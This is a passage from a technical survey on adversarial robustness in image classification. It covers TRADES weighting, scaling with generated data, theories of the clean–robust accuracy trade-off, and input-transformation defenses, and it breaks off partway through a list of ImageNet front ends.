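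Suppose a two-class network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.6 on the worst altered version. The accuracy term is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23. When the divergence is weighted by β = 1, the total loss is 0.33, and about two thirds of it comes from the divergence. With β = 6, the total is 1.46 and the divergence term contributes 93% of it, so training mainly pushes the network to keep its predictions stable.

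The attack inside TRADES increases the divergence, while the attack of Mądry and colleagues increases the loss against the true label. The TRADES attack cannot start from the image itself, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero there. Zhang and colleagues therefore first add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, then take ten PGD steps of size 0.007 at a budget of 0.031.

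The effect of the weight was measured directly. All figures in the table are for CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured under 20-step PGD at an L-infinity perturbation radius of 0.031.

| Network | Weight β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| ResNet-18 | 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| ResNet-18 | 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
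| ResNet-18 | 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| ResNet-18 | 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |

As the weight increased, the ResNet-18 gained less robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy it lost. Between weights of 0.1 and 1, it gained about four points for each point lost. Between 1 and 5, it gained 5.96 points and lost 5.29, and in the last step, from 4 to 5, it lost three times as much clean accuracy as it gained in robust accuracy. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, the same range of weights changed clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the task being easier.

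The larger network's accuracy under attack barely changed when the attack ran for 1,000 steps (48.90% and 56.43%), so the 20-step results were not caused by stopping the attack too early. AutoAttack gives lower accuracy for networks of this kind, as the next comparisons show, but the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy has persisted. In *ExGrad* (2026), raising the TRADES weight from 3 to 9 lowered clean accuracy from 84.94% to 82.40% and raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 50.23% to 53.12%.

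Changing the training budget can similarly trade clean accuracy for robustness. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* includes ordinary adversarial training of a ResNet-18 at several budgets, each tested with PGD at 8/255. Training at 1/255 gave 93.09% clean and 20.50% robust accuracy, training at 4/255 gave 88.51% and 36.57%, and training at 8/255 gave 84.07% and 43.10%. Both adjustments move a model along a trade-off curve. Larger networks and more training images have shifted that curve, but whether it has to exist at all is a theoretical question.

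### Wider networks

A network needs a more complicated decision boundary, and therefore more capacity, to classify a whole box around each point correctly than to classify the point alone. Mądry and colleagues found that some small networks gave every image the same label when trained against PGD, although the same networks worked well with ordinary training. The loss on adversarial examples fell as they made the networks larger.

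In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 and the larger WideResNet-28-10 with the same methods. WideResNet-28-10 has 28 layers with ten times as many filters in each as the basic design. With standard adversarial training, the larger network raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 87.49% and AutoAttack accuracy from 46.74% to 50.96%. With TRADES, it raised clean accuracy from 79.67% to 85.35% and AutoAttack accuracy from 47.62% to 51.88%. Undefended networks of the same two designs differ by only about 0.3 points in clean accuracy, 95.09% against 95.37%, according to *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*. The larger network thus adds about four to six points on both measures in adversarial training, but very little clean accuracy without it.

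### Unlabeled and generated images

CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are too few for adversarial training, because a large network can learn to resist attacks on them without resisting attacks on new images. The stability term of TRADES needs no labels, so unlabeled images can help make up for the shortage, as long as the network's prediction on them should not change under attack.

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives the full method, called robust self-training. A network trained normally on the labeled images first predicts labels for the unlabeled ones. A second, robust network then trains on both sets. It minimizes the TRADES loss on labeled images, and on unlabeled images it matches the first network's predictions on both the original image and its attacked version. One weight balances the two sets, and the TRADES weight β keeps its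 usual role in each.

Defenders can train on generated images instead of collecting extra ones. A diffusion model trained on the CIFAR-10 training set can produce as many new images as the defender's compute allows. Sven Gowal's group trained two WideResNet-70-16 networks, one in 2020 and one in 2021. The 2020 network used extra data, as *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) notes, while the 2021 network used generated images. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists the 2020 network at 91.10% clean and 65.87% AutoAttack accuracy, and the 2021 network at 88.74% and 66.10%. The network trained with generated images thus matched the earlier one on robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy was 2.4 points lower.

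Better generators have since closed that gap. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) lists a 2023 network trained with additional synthetic images at 93.27% clean and 71.07% AutoAttack accuracy, about two points higher on clean images and five points higher under attack than the 2020 network.

### The 2024 scaling study

By 2023 it was clear that larger networks and more training data improved robustness, but nobody knew in what proportion to increase them. Bartoldson and colleagues borrowed a method from research on language models, where scaling laws predict a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on sets of 5 million to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images. The images came from seven versions of three generators, and their quality was measured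 by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. FID ranged from 35.54 for the worst generator to 1.65 for the best.

All the networks trained with TRADES at a weight of 5, against a ten-step attack at 8/255. With rare exceptions each network met each generated image only once, so that the fit would capture the value of a new image and not of a repetition. The main formula is

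loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. A, B, E, α and β are constants to fit, and this β is not the TRADES weight. The first fraction is the part of the loss that a larger network would remove, and the second is the part that more images would remove. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited size and data. Bartoldson and colleagues let B and E depend on the FID, so that lower-quality images help less and leave a higher minimum loss.

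Researchers fitted the formula's basic constants to 40 runs on the best images, and the effect of image quality to runs on images from three other generator versions. The formula then predicted the loss on images from two versions not used in the fit. With good images, the most efficient way to lower the loss was to increase network size and data at about the same rate. By this standard, the previous record-holding model was too large for the amount of data it was trained on.

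The formula recommended a smaller network and more images for the same training computation as the previous record, a network with 267 million parameters that reached 70.69% AutoAttack accuracy. The resulting network had 79 million parameters and reached 71.59% AutoAttack accuracy and 93.11% clean accuracy. Another network, trained on generated images instead of the original CIFAR-10 images, reached 71.7% AutoAttack accuracy and 93.27% clean accuracy.

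At a larger scale, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WideResNet-94-16 on 500 million samples, equivalent to 10,000 passes through the original training set. They used seven generated images for every real one, and 300 million of the generated images were distinct. The model reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Network | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
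|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | None | 87.3% | 44.04% |
| Gowal's group, 2020 | Collected | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Gowal's group, 2021 | Generated | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| Record holder of 2023 | Generated | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 79 million parameters | Generated | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, largest run | Generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The best network's clean accuracy is only 1.5 points below the 95.2% of the undefended 2017 network. This comparison understates the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training, since undefended networks have also improved, and Bunzel still finds a substantial loss when comparing networks of the same design. Even so, robust accuracy rose by almost 30 points while clean accuracy rose by six, and changing the TRADES weight could not have produced both gains.

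Scaling alone will not continue the trend for long, because the fitted curves level off near 90% robust accuracy, close to what people achieve on the same attacked images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching 90% would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs current in 2024. Their own best run took a little over 10^21. The estimate extrapolates across nine orders of magnitude and covers one family of networks on one small dataset, so the exact figure is unreliable. Still, it is hard to dispute that the next few points from scaling will take far more computation than the last few.

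The record for adversarial training alone appears to be unbroken. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists the WideResNet-94-16 first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10. The higher figure in Bunzel's survey, 75.28%, is for MeanSparse, which adds a sparsifying step to an adversarially trained network.

### Attempts to win back clean accuracy

Few groups can train on hundreds of millions of images, so much recent work looks for a better tradeoff between clean accuracy and robustness using only the original 50,000. This work usually focuses on the training images near a decision boundary. Researchers had disagreed for years about whether to give these images more weight or less.

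In *Robust Alignment* (April 2026), Wang and colleagues varied the size of the training perturbation only on boundary images, which they defined as images that the network labels correctly but that an attack with a tenth of the usual budget (0.8/255) can flip. Robust accuracy hardly changed, even when they removed the perturbation, while a small perturbation improved clean accuracy. Doing the same to the other images badly damaged robust accuracy. Large perturbations of the boundary images therefore seem to complicate the decision boundary without improving robustness.

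The method gives boundary images a small, fixed perturbation and adds a new term to the loss. To compute this term, it makes two random variants of an image, for instance by cropping and flipping, attacks both, and blends the attacked variants into one image. The term trains the network to match its output on the blend to the same blend of its outputs on the two unattacked variants. This is meant to let the network's internal representation of an image shift gradually as the perturbation grows, as long as the label stays the same, whereas ordinary adversarial training trains the network to give the same output everywhere in the perturbation ball.

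The method's gains are small. On a ResNet-18 it reached 83.69% clean and 47.94% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 82.92% and 46.74% for ordinary adversarial training. On a WideResNet-28-10 it reached 87.54% and 51.76%, compared with 87.49% and 50.96%, and the 0.05-point difference in clean accuracy is well within the variation between runs. A version built on a stronger training recipe, on a network similar to ResNet-18, reached 82.76% and 51.65%, ahead of the best 2025 method in the same comparison (82.27% and 50.75%). An undefended ResNet-18 has about 95% clean accuracy, so these methods recover perhaps one of the twelve points of clean accuracy lost to ordinary adversarial training.

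*ExGrad*, from October 2026, subtracts a gradient computed on clean images during adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, its mildest setting improved clean accuracy by 3.84 points and AutoAttack accuracy by 1.75 over adversarial weight perturbation, a baseline that perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training. On CIFAR-10, the benefit depended heavily on the setting. The strongest setting raised accuracy under 20-step PGD to 59.23% but lowered both clean and AutoAttack accuracy, so the PGD gain did not reflect greater robustness, and tuning with PGD alone would have selected the wrong setting.

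Another approach starts from a network with high clean accuracy and changes as little of it as possible. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) used a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet that scored 96.26% on clean CIFAR-10 images. During adversarial training, 5% of its weights accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient. They updated only these weights and froze the rest.

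Adversarial training with most of the original network's weights frozen reached 82.55% clean and 41.61% AutoAttack accuracy, against 85.04% and 41.16% when every weight could change. Freezing preserved robust accuracy but lost a further 2.5 points of clean accuracy, so keeping most of the network intact did not preserve its accuracy on clean images. With the TRADES objective, freezing compared slightly better, at 87.00% and 41.04% against 86.24% and 41.38%. The method saves about 15% of peak memory but no time, since the computer still calculates every gradient. Its developers state that it does not remove the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

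*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (September 2026) reports 93.85% clean accuracy and 45.16% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 with a single ResNet-18. Ordinary adversarial training of the same architecture gave 84.07% and 43.10%. During training, the method samples the attack budget from 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8/255, with extra weight on 0. The network takes this budget as an extra input, which a small added module uses to rescale and shift the signals in each layer.

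The budget is also an input at test time, and the two headline figures, 93.85% and 45.16%, come from different settings of it. With the input at 0/255, clean accuracy is 93.85% and accuracy under attack at 8/255 is 11.68%. With the input at 8/255, clean accuracy is 87.44% and accuracy under attack at 8/255 is 45.16%. A defender who cannot tell whether a picture has been attacked must choose one setting for all pictures, so the fair pair for a defense at 8/255 is 87.44% and 45.16%. This would still beat ordinary adversarial training on both measures.

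AutoAttack reverses the result, leaving the network with 25.28% at 8/255, against 31.29% for ordinary adversarial training in the same tests. On a WideResNet-28-10 the gap is wider, 24.47% against 37.51%. The paper claims that the method matches or beats the best ordinary network at every budget and under every attack, but results in its appendix contradict this at 4/255 and 8/255. The baseline is also weak. Wang and colleagues got 46.74% under AutoAttack from ordinary adversarial training of a ResNet-18, about 15 points more than the ordinary network in this comparison. The method's advantage holds up better at small budgets. At 1/255, the ResNet-18 keeps 84.25% under AutoAttack, against 83.65% for the same design trained for that budget, although this again requires the defender to know the budget in advance.

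## Why clean and robust accuracy trade off

Nearly every adversarially trained network in the comparisons above has lower clean accuracy than an undefended network of similar size. Theorists disagree about the cause. Some attribute the loss to the images themselves, in which case no training method can remove it. Others attribute it to a shortage of training images, which more data should fix. Other proposed causes are the limited size of networks and the perturbation budget, which sometimes lets an attacker change what a picture shows.

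In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) measured how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their undefended network had 92.20% clean accuracy. Adversarial training lowered this to 89.64% at a budget of 2/255, 86.54% at 4/255 and 79.57% at 8/255. When they trained on an even mix of clean and attacked images at 8/255, clean accuracy rose to 84.72%, but robust accuracy fell from 41.93% to 37.56%. Clean accuracy was still below that of the undefended network, so leaving clean images out of training cannot be the whole cause of the loss.

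### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Their explanation rests on an invented task with two equally common labels, +1 and −1. Each input is a list of d + 1 numbers, called features. If y is the correct label, the features behave as follows:

- The first feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- Each of the other d features follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η (eta) is small.

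Suppose p is 0.95, d is 3,072 and η is 3/√3,072, or about 0.054. The first feature gives the right label 95% of the time. Each weak feature's sign is right only about 52% of the time, but averaging all 3,072 cancels most of the noise, leaving a standard deviation of 0.018. The mean is three times as far from zero, so the sign of the average is right 99.87% of the time. A classifier trained only for clean accuracy should therefore rely on the weak features.

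An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 2η, about 0.108, can subtract 2ηy from every weak feature. This moves each weak feature's mean from ηy to −ηy, so its distribution matches that of the opposite label. The averaging classifier's accuracy drops from 99.87% to 0.13%. The first feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.108 cannot reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature scores 95% on both clean and attacked inputs.

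Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can escape this conflict. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then at a budget of 2η or more

robust accuracy ≤ δ × p / (1 − p).

With p = 0.95, p/(1 − p) is 19, so a classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy (δ = 0.01) has at most 19% robust accuracy. The bound rises to 76% at 96% clean accuracy and to 95% at 95% clean accuracy. The classifier based on the reliable feature attains this last bound.

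The cap follows from counting errors on 10,000 clean inputs. The reliable feature is wrong in about 500 of them, and there it conflicts with the weak features. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can make only 100 errors, so it can follow the reliable feature in at most 100 of these 500 conflicts, or 20%. The attacker then reverses the weak features in all 10,000 inputs. In 9,500 of them, the reliable feature is right and now conflicts with the weak ones. The classifier can't distinguish these conflicts from the earlier ones, so it again follows the reliable feature at most 20% of the time and gets at most 1,900 right. In the other 500 inputs, all the features now favor the wrong label. A classifier that makes all 100 of its allowed errors on the clean conflicts must follow the features whenever they agree, so it gets these 500 wrong. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most 1,900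 out of 10,000, or 19%.

More data would not help, because the same kind of input requires opposite answers depending on whether an attacker has changed it. The training method also matters. Tsipras and colleagues show that, for a standard type of linear classifier and a slightly larger η, ordinary training gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives p on both. The difference comes from the penalty ε‖w‖₁ for the linear classifier in the first section. A unit of weight on a weak feature adds η to the correct score on average but lets the attacker subtract at least 2η, so adversarial training drops the weak features.

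The same pattern appeared in a linear classifier trained to distinguish handwritten 5s from 7s. Adversarial training gave no weight to pixels whose correlation with the label fell below a threshold set by the perturbation budget. Ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier, and adding less correlated pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy.

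The argument holds only if the robust evidence is sometimes wrong and the fragile evidence can correct it. The first condition may not hold for photographs, since people seem to recognize them accurately from robust evidence alone. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use fragile features that people ignore.

### Splitting the robust error

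Zhang and colleagues base TRADES on splitting robust error into natural error (clean images the classifier gets wrong) and boundary error (clean images it gets right but an attacker can flip). In the invented task above, the averaging classifier has a natural error of 0.13% and a boundary error of 99.74%, while a classifier that uses only the reliable feature has 5% and 0%. The best CIFAR-10 network in the 2024 scaling study has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, so its natural error is 6.32% and its boundary error is 19.97%. About three quarters of its robust error therefore comes from images that it classifies correctly when they are not attacked.

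For any classifier, robust error is the sum of natural error and boundary error. The two trade off only if lowering one raises the other, and Zhang and colleagues constructed a case where this is unavoidable. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between negative and positive in stripes as wide as the perturbation budget. With a budget of 0.1, inputs from 0 to 0.1 are negative and those from 0.1 to 0.2 are positive. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but an attacker can push every input into a neighboring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that labels every input positive has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is also 50%, the lowest possible in this case.

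In this example, the classes touch everywhere, so a change within the budget can turn any input into a genuine member of the other class. Photographs of cats and dogs need not be arranged this way. The example proves that some tasks have an unavoidable trade-off, but finding out whether image recognition is one of them requires measurements of real images.

### Predictive features that people cannot see

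In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues looked for the weak features in real image sets. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the dataset. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, and robustly useful if this average stays positive after an attacker has lowered y·f(x) as far as the budget allows. A useful feature that is not robustly useful is called non-robust. In the invented task, the attack lowers the usefulness of the reliable feature from 0.90 to 0.79 and that of each weak feature from 0.054 to −0.054, so the weak features become evidence for the wrong label.

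The main experiment tested whether a network can learn to recognize real objects from adversarial perturbations alone:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another label, such as "cat".
2. Alter the image slightly until an undefended network classifies it as a cat.
3. Store the altered image under the label "cat". People still see a dog, so the whole training set looks mislabeled to them.
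4. Train a new network on these images in the ordinary way, and test it on the original test images with their correct labels.

The new network reached 63.3% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set when the wrong labels were chosen at random, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and 10% for guessing. A harder version gave every image in a class the same wrong label, so that all dogs were labeled "cat". A network that learned the visible shape of a dog from this set would call real dogs cats and do worse than guessing, but the network trained on it still reached 43.7%. On a subset of ImageNet with a few broad classes, accuracy was 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with the same wrong label for each class.

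A second experiment removed the fragile features instead. For each training image, the researchers started from an unrelated picture and changed it until it produced nearly the same values as the training image in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. A classifier trained normally on these substitutes had good accuracy on both clean and attacked test images. When they used an undefended network to make the substitutes, clean accuracy was still good but robust accuracy was almost zero.

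Both results are strong evidence that undefended networks use real, predictive patterns that people do not notice. They are also evidence against the view that adversarial examples are only errors caused by too little training data, since such errors would not help a new network recognize new images. Some adversarial examples may still be errors. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who built perturbations that fool a network but are no use for training a new one. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the non-robust features are useful, because the datasets contain only features extracted from networks trained with labels.

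The experiments support the trade-off less directly. Giving up non-robust features lowers clean accuracy only if they contain information that the robust features lack. Ilyas and colleagues describe a task in which the non-robust features contain no such information. Many classifiers are perfectly accurate on this task, and ordinary training produces a fragile one, while adversarial training produces one that is also perfectly robust.

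### Classes that lie far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested whether the classes in real image sets are close enough to force a trade-off. They measured the L-infinity distance from every image to the nearest training image with a different label, and recorded the smallest distance in each dataset. If this distance is more than twice the perturbation budget, the balls around images of different classes cannot overlap.

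| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Twice the usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.062 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.062 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.2 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.01 |

The SVHN figures leave out three duplicate or very noisy images, and Restricted ImageNet has a few similar exceptions. On CIFAR-10, the closest pair of training images from different classes differs by 54 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. If an attacker moved both images 8 steps toward each other, they would still be 38 steps apart.

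Yang and colleagues then prove that if classes are separated, some classifier has perfect clean and robust accuracy. The classifier picks the class whose nearest possible member is closest to the input. If classes are 0.212 apart, an unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 0.212 from every other. An attacker who moves the image by 0.031 can raise the first distance to at most 0.031 and lower the others to no less than 0.181, so the label stays the same. The same holds for any budget up to half the separation.

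The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues is correct for data like theirs, where the classes overlap because the reliable feature is sometimes wrong and normally distributed features can take any value. The benchmark images show no such overlap. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is a product of current training methods and "not intrinsic".

That conclusion goes beyond the measurements. The L-infinity distance between two images is the largest difference across their 3,072 values. Two unrelated photographs nearly always differ by more than 54 steps in at least one value, whatever they show, so a finite set of images is easy to separate. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns all the images a class could contain, while their measurements cover only the images in the datasets.

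The classifier in the proof also depends on the set of all possible cat images. With only the training images, one can instead compute the distance to the nearest training cat, which makes the classifier a nearest-neighbor rule on raw pixels. Separation guarantees that a test photograph of a cat is far from every training dog, but not that it is closer to a training cat than to a training dog, so the rule could be wrong on many clean test images. The theorem shows that a perfect classifier can exist, but not how to learn one from 50,000 examples.

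### Too few training images

Adversarially trained networks do very well on their training images but much worse on test images. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Yang and colleagues, an adversarially trained network correctly labeled 99.84% of the clean training images and about 93% of the attacked ones. On test images, it scored 83.51% on clean images and 43.51% on attacked ones. An undefended network lost only about six points of clean accuracy between training and test. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) also reports a gap of about 50 points in robust accuracy between training and test. When a network fits the attacked training images this well, its low robust accuracy on test images is a failure to generalize, not a failure to find a suitable decision boundary on the training images.

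Dropout, which switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting, narrows the gap. When Yang and colleagues added it to TRADES with a weight of 6, CIFAR-10 test accuracy rose from 84.46% to 84.69% on clean images and from 48.58% to 52.32% under ten-step PGD. With ordinary adversarial training, it raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but slightly lowered robust accuracy. These gains are smaller than those from more training images.

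Schmidt and colleagues explain why robust accuracy needs more data, using two classes whose average images are negatives of each other. Suppose each image has a million values, the average image of the positive class consists of +1s and −1s, and every value has random noise with a standard deviation of 10. A learner can use a single positive example as the weights of a linear classifier. A new positive image then scores about 1,000,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 100,000, so the classifier almost always labels it correctly.

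The same classifier is easy to attack. Its weights are mostly noise, and their absolute values add up to about 8 million. An attacker with a budget of 0.25 can shift the score by 0.25 times this sum, or 2 million, which is enough to reverse it. If the learner averages 25 examples, the noise in each weight shrinks fivefold while the true pattern stays. The sum of absolute weights falls to about 1.8 million, and the attacker can shift the score by only 450,000. The learner therefore needs more than one example for robust accuracy, although one is enough for clean accuracy.

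Schmidt and colleagues prove that, in one model of image data, every learning algorithm needs more examples for robust accuracy as images get larger. For images with d values, the number needed grows roughly as ε²√d, apart from a logarithmic factor. A learner with fewer examples does hardly better than guessing on attacked images. In a second model, in which every value is either +1 or −1, rounding each value to the nearer of the two restores robustness without extra data. MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, which helps explain why robustness reduces clean accuracy so little there. Rounding a color photograph this way would destroy much of its information.

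This theory explains low robust accuracy, but not why clean accuracy falls. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* explains the fall with an example in which extra training data make a learner worse, although every label is correct and the true rule is simple. Suppose the correct output for inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ is x₁ + 2x₃. A learner sees one example, (0, 0, 1) with output 2, and chooses the smallest weights that fit it, (0, 0, 2). It wrongly ignores the first input and correctly ignores the second.

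The learner then receives a second correct example, (1, 1, 0) with output 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (0.5, 0.5, 2), which split the weight evenly between the first two inputs. The first weight is now closer to its correct value, but the second, which was correct, is now wrong. If the first input has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 10, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. Another independent example would bring the error to zero.

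Adversarial training also adds correctly labeled examples, clustered tightly around the original images. A network with far more weights than training images can fit them in many ways, and the extra examples can push it toward a fit that is worse elsewhere. If this explanation is right, the loss of clean accuracy should shrink as the training set grows, and the paper reports that it does on CIFAR-10. Tsipras and colleagues saw a different trend, most clearly on MNIST, where adversarial training improved clean accuracy when training images were scarce and reduced it once they were plentiful. Neither experiment can show what happens with unlimited data, since both are limited to the size of a public dataset.

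Robust self-training, described in the previous section, tests the finite-data account by adding unlabeled images on which the robust network must match the predictions of a normally trained one. For linear regression with noiseless labels, the 2020 paper proves that the method reaches the best possible robust error with no higher clean error than ordinary training. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports that the method removes most of the gap in a small artificial problem where the true function is a staircase. On CIFAR-10, it improved both clean and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training at every training set size. The additional images appear essential, since clean accuracy was 84% to 85% when Yang and colleagues restricted a version of the method to labeled data, against 93.81% for an undefended network.

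Wang and colleagues proved in 2026 that, in the two-class model of Schmidt and colleagues, about √d unlabeled images can close the gap between the error bounds for clean and attacked inputs. Their method uses altered copies of the training images instead of new ones, which may be one reason its gains on CIFAR-10 are small.

The best evidence for the finite-data account is that training on generated images raised both clean and robust accuracy, which a fixed conflict between the two would have prevented. Some conflict may remain, because even with 300 million distinct generated images, clean accuracy stayed below that of undefended networks.

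### Superposition and network capacity

A newer explanation involves superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. Interpretability researchers believe this is possible because only a few features are active in any one image. Each feature has a direction in the space of the units' values. With more features than units, these directions cannot all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others.

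*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) argues that attackers exploit this overlap. Suppose a feature overlaps with 50 others by 0.1 each. If an attacker activates each of the 50 by 0.1, each adds only 0.01 to the first feature, but together they add 0.5. Ordinary images rarely activate so many overlapping features at once. Small effects add up similarly in a linear classifier, but here they can do so in every layer.

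The researchers tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. These networks store more features when fewer are active in each input, so the researchers could control superposition by changing the data. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped temporarily when the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and features overlapped about twice as much in the undefended networks as in the robust ones.

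The evidence from full-sized image networks is weaker because nobody can yet set their level of superposition directly. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to describe a layer's activity with a few features at a time. These described adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks more accurately than undefended ones, which suggests that adversarially trained networks have less superposition. PGD attacks also raised the number of active features in the last stage of the network from about 126 to 351, while a one-step attack barely changed it. All these experiments used one-step attacks, or attacks or training with L2 limits, so they are only indirect evidence about L-infinity robustness at 8/255. Gorton and Lewis say that other causes may contribute and that they cannot measure how much superposition contributes in real networks.

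If superposition is the main cause, a robust network will always need to be larger to reach the same clean accuracy, because avoiding overlap means storing fewer features. This fits the finding that extra width raises clean accuracy by several points in adversarially trained networks but hardly at all in undefended ones. Other capacity explanations predict the same, however. Robust networks also reach near-perfect accuracy on their training images, which is evidence against a simple shortage of capacity, at least on CIFAR-10. The finite-data account predicts that result, unlike superposition alone.

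### Images that change meaning within the budget

All the theories so far assume that the original label stays correct after the attack. This is sometimes false at 8/255 on 32-by-32-pixel images. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team labeled the altered images and then the originals. They were on average about 25 percentage points less accurate on the altered images, and each person was at least 21 points less accurate.

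If people labeled all the other 7,371 altered images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. Under the same assumption, GPT-4, which labeled 44.12% of the 2,629 images correctly, would reach 85.31%. The human figure is close to the limit of about 90% that the scaling study predicted for ever larger networks and datasets.

The researchers also estimated how many altered images no longer showed their original class. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labelers named its original class, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727, or 7.27% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had created a misleading object, so the network and most labelers gave the same wrong answer. The others showed nothing recognizable. For example, one image with the correct label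 "horse" no longer looked like a horse to the labelers.

These numbers are rough. Three researchers are a small and unrepresentative panel, and because the attack targeted the network, an attacker who could optimize images against a person might lower human accuracy further. But the 2,629 images include the 632 that the network got wrong even without an attack, and some of those were probably hard for people from the start. A 25-point drop on 2,629 images is about 660 images, or 6.6 points on the full test set, so about 3 of the 9.5 points that people lose may not be caused by the attack.

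The finding is consistent with the separation of classes, because a perturbed horse can look like another animal and still be far from every photograph of that other animal in the dataset. But it means that the classifier in the proof by Yang and colleagues would be scored as correct for answering "horse" when people see something else. Perfect robust accuracy at 8/255 would therefore be a defect in some cases.

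A limit on robust accuracy does not by itself lower clean accuracy, but it could do so through adversarial training, which teaches the network to keep the original label on every perturbed image, including any that no longer match it. Bartoldson and colleagues report preliminary signs that training attacks also create such images. Wang and colleagues found that using smaller perturbations for images near the decision boundary improves clean accuracy and hardly affects robustness. They give a different reason, but their result would also be consistent with this explanation.

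Without the 727 invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for humans rises to 96.46%. The perturbation budget thus accounts for about 7 of the network's 26 points of robust error. The other 19 points come from images that at least some of the labelers could still recognize, so a better classifier could in principle get them right.

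## Transforming or regenerating the image before classification

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by changing the weights that the classifier applies to every image. A defender can instead keep a normally trained classifier f and place a front end g before it, so the system computes f(g(x)). The front end should turn an attacked image into one that f labels correctly and return an ordinary image almost unchanged. If it did both perfectly, a CIFAR-10 network with 95% clean accuracy would keep 95% under attack. The defender could also put the same front end before many classifiers, without the computation that adversarial training requires.

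A front end withstands white-box attacks only if the L-infinity ball around the original image contains no image that the classifier mislabels after processing. Removing perturbations computed against the bare classifier is not enough, because a white-box attacker can search the ball for images that are still mislabeled after processing. Most early results for front ends came from attacks that did not include this search.

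### Five transformations of ImageNet photographs

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2018), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, tested five front ends on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, which has 76% clean accuracy without a defense:

- Bit-depth reduction rounds each color value to 3 bits, which leaves eight levels.
- JPEG compression describes each small block of the picture as a mix of wave patterns and rounds the amount of each pattern. The researchers used quality level 75 out of 100.
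- Cropping and rescaling takes 30 random crops of 90 by 90 pixels from a picture of 224 by 224, enlarges each one and averages the classifier's predictions.
- Total variation minimization drops half of the pixels at random and rebuilds the picture from the rest.
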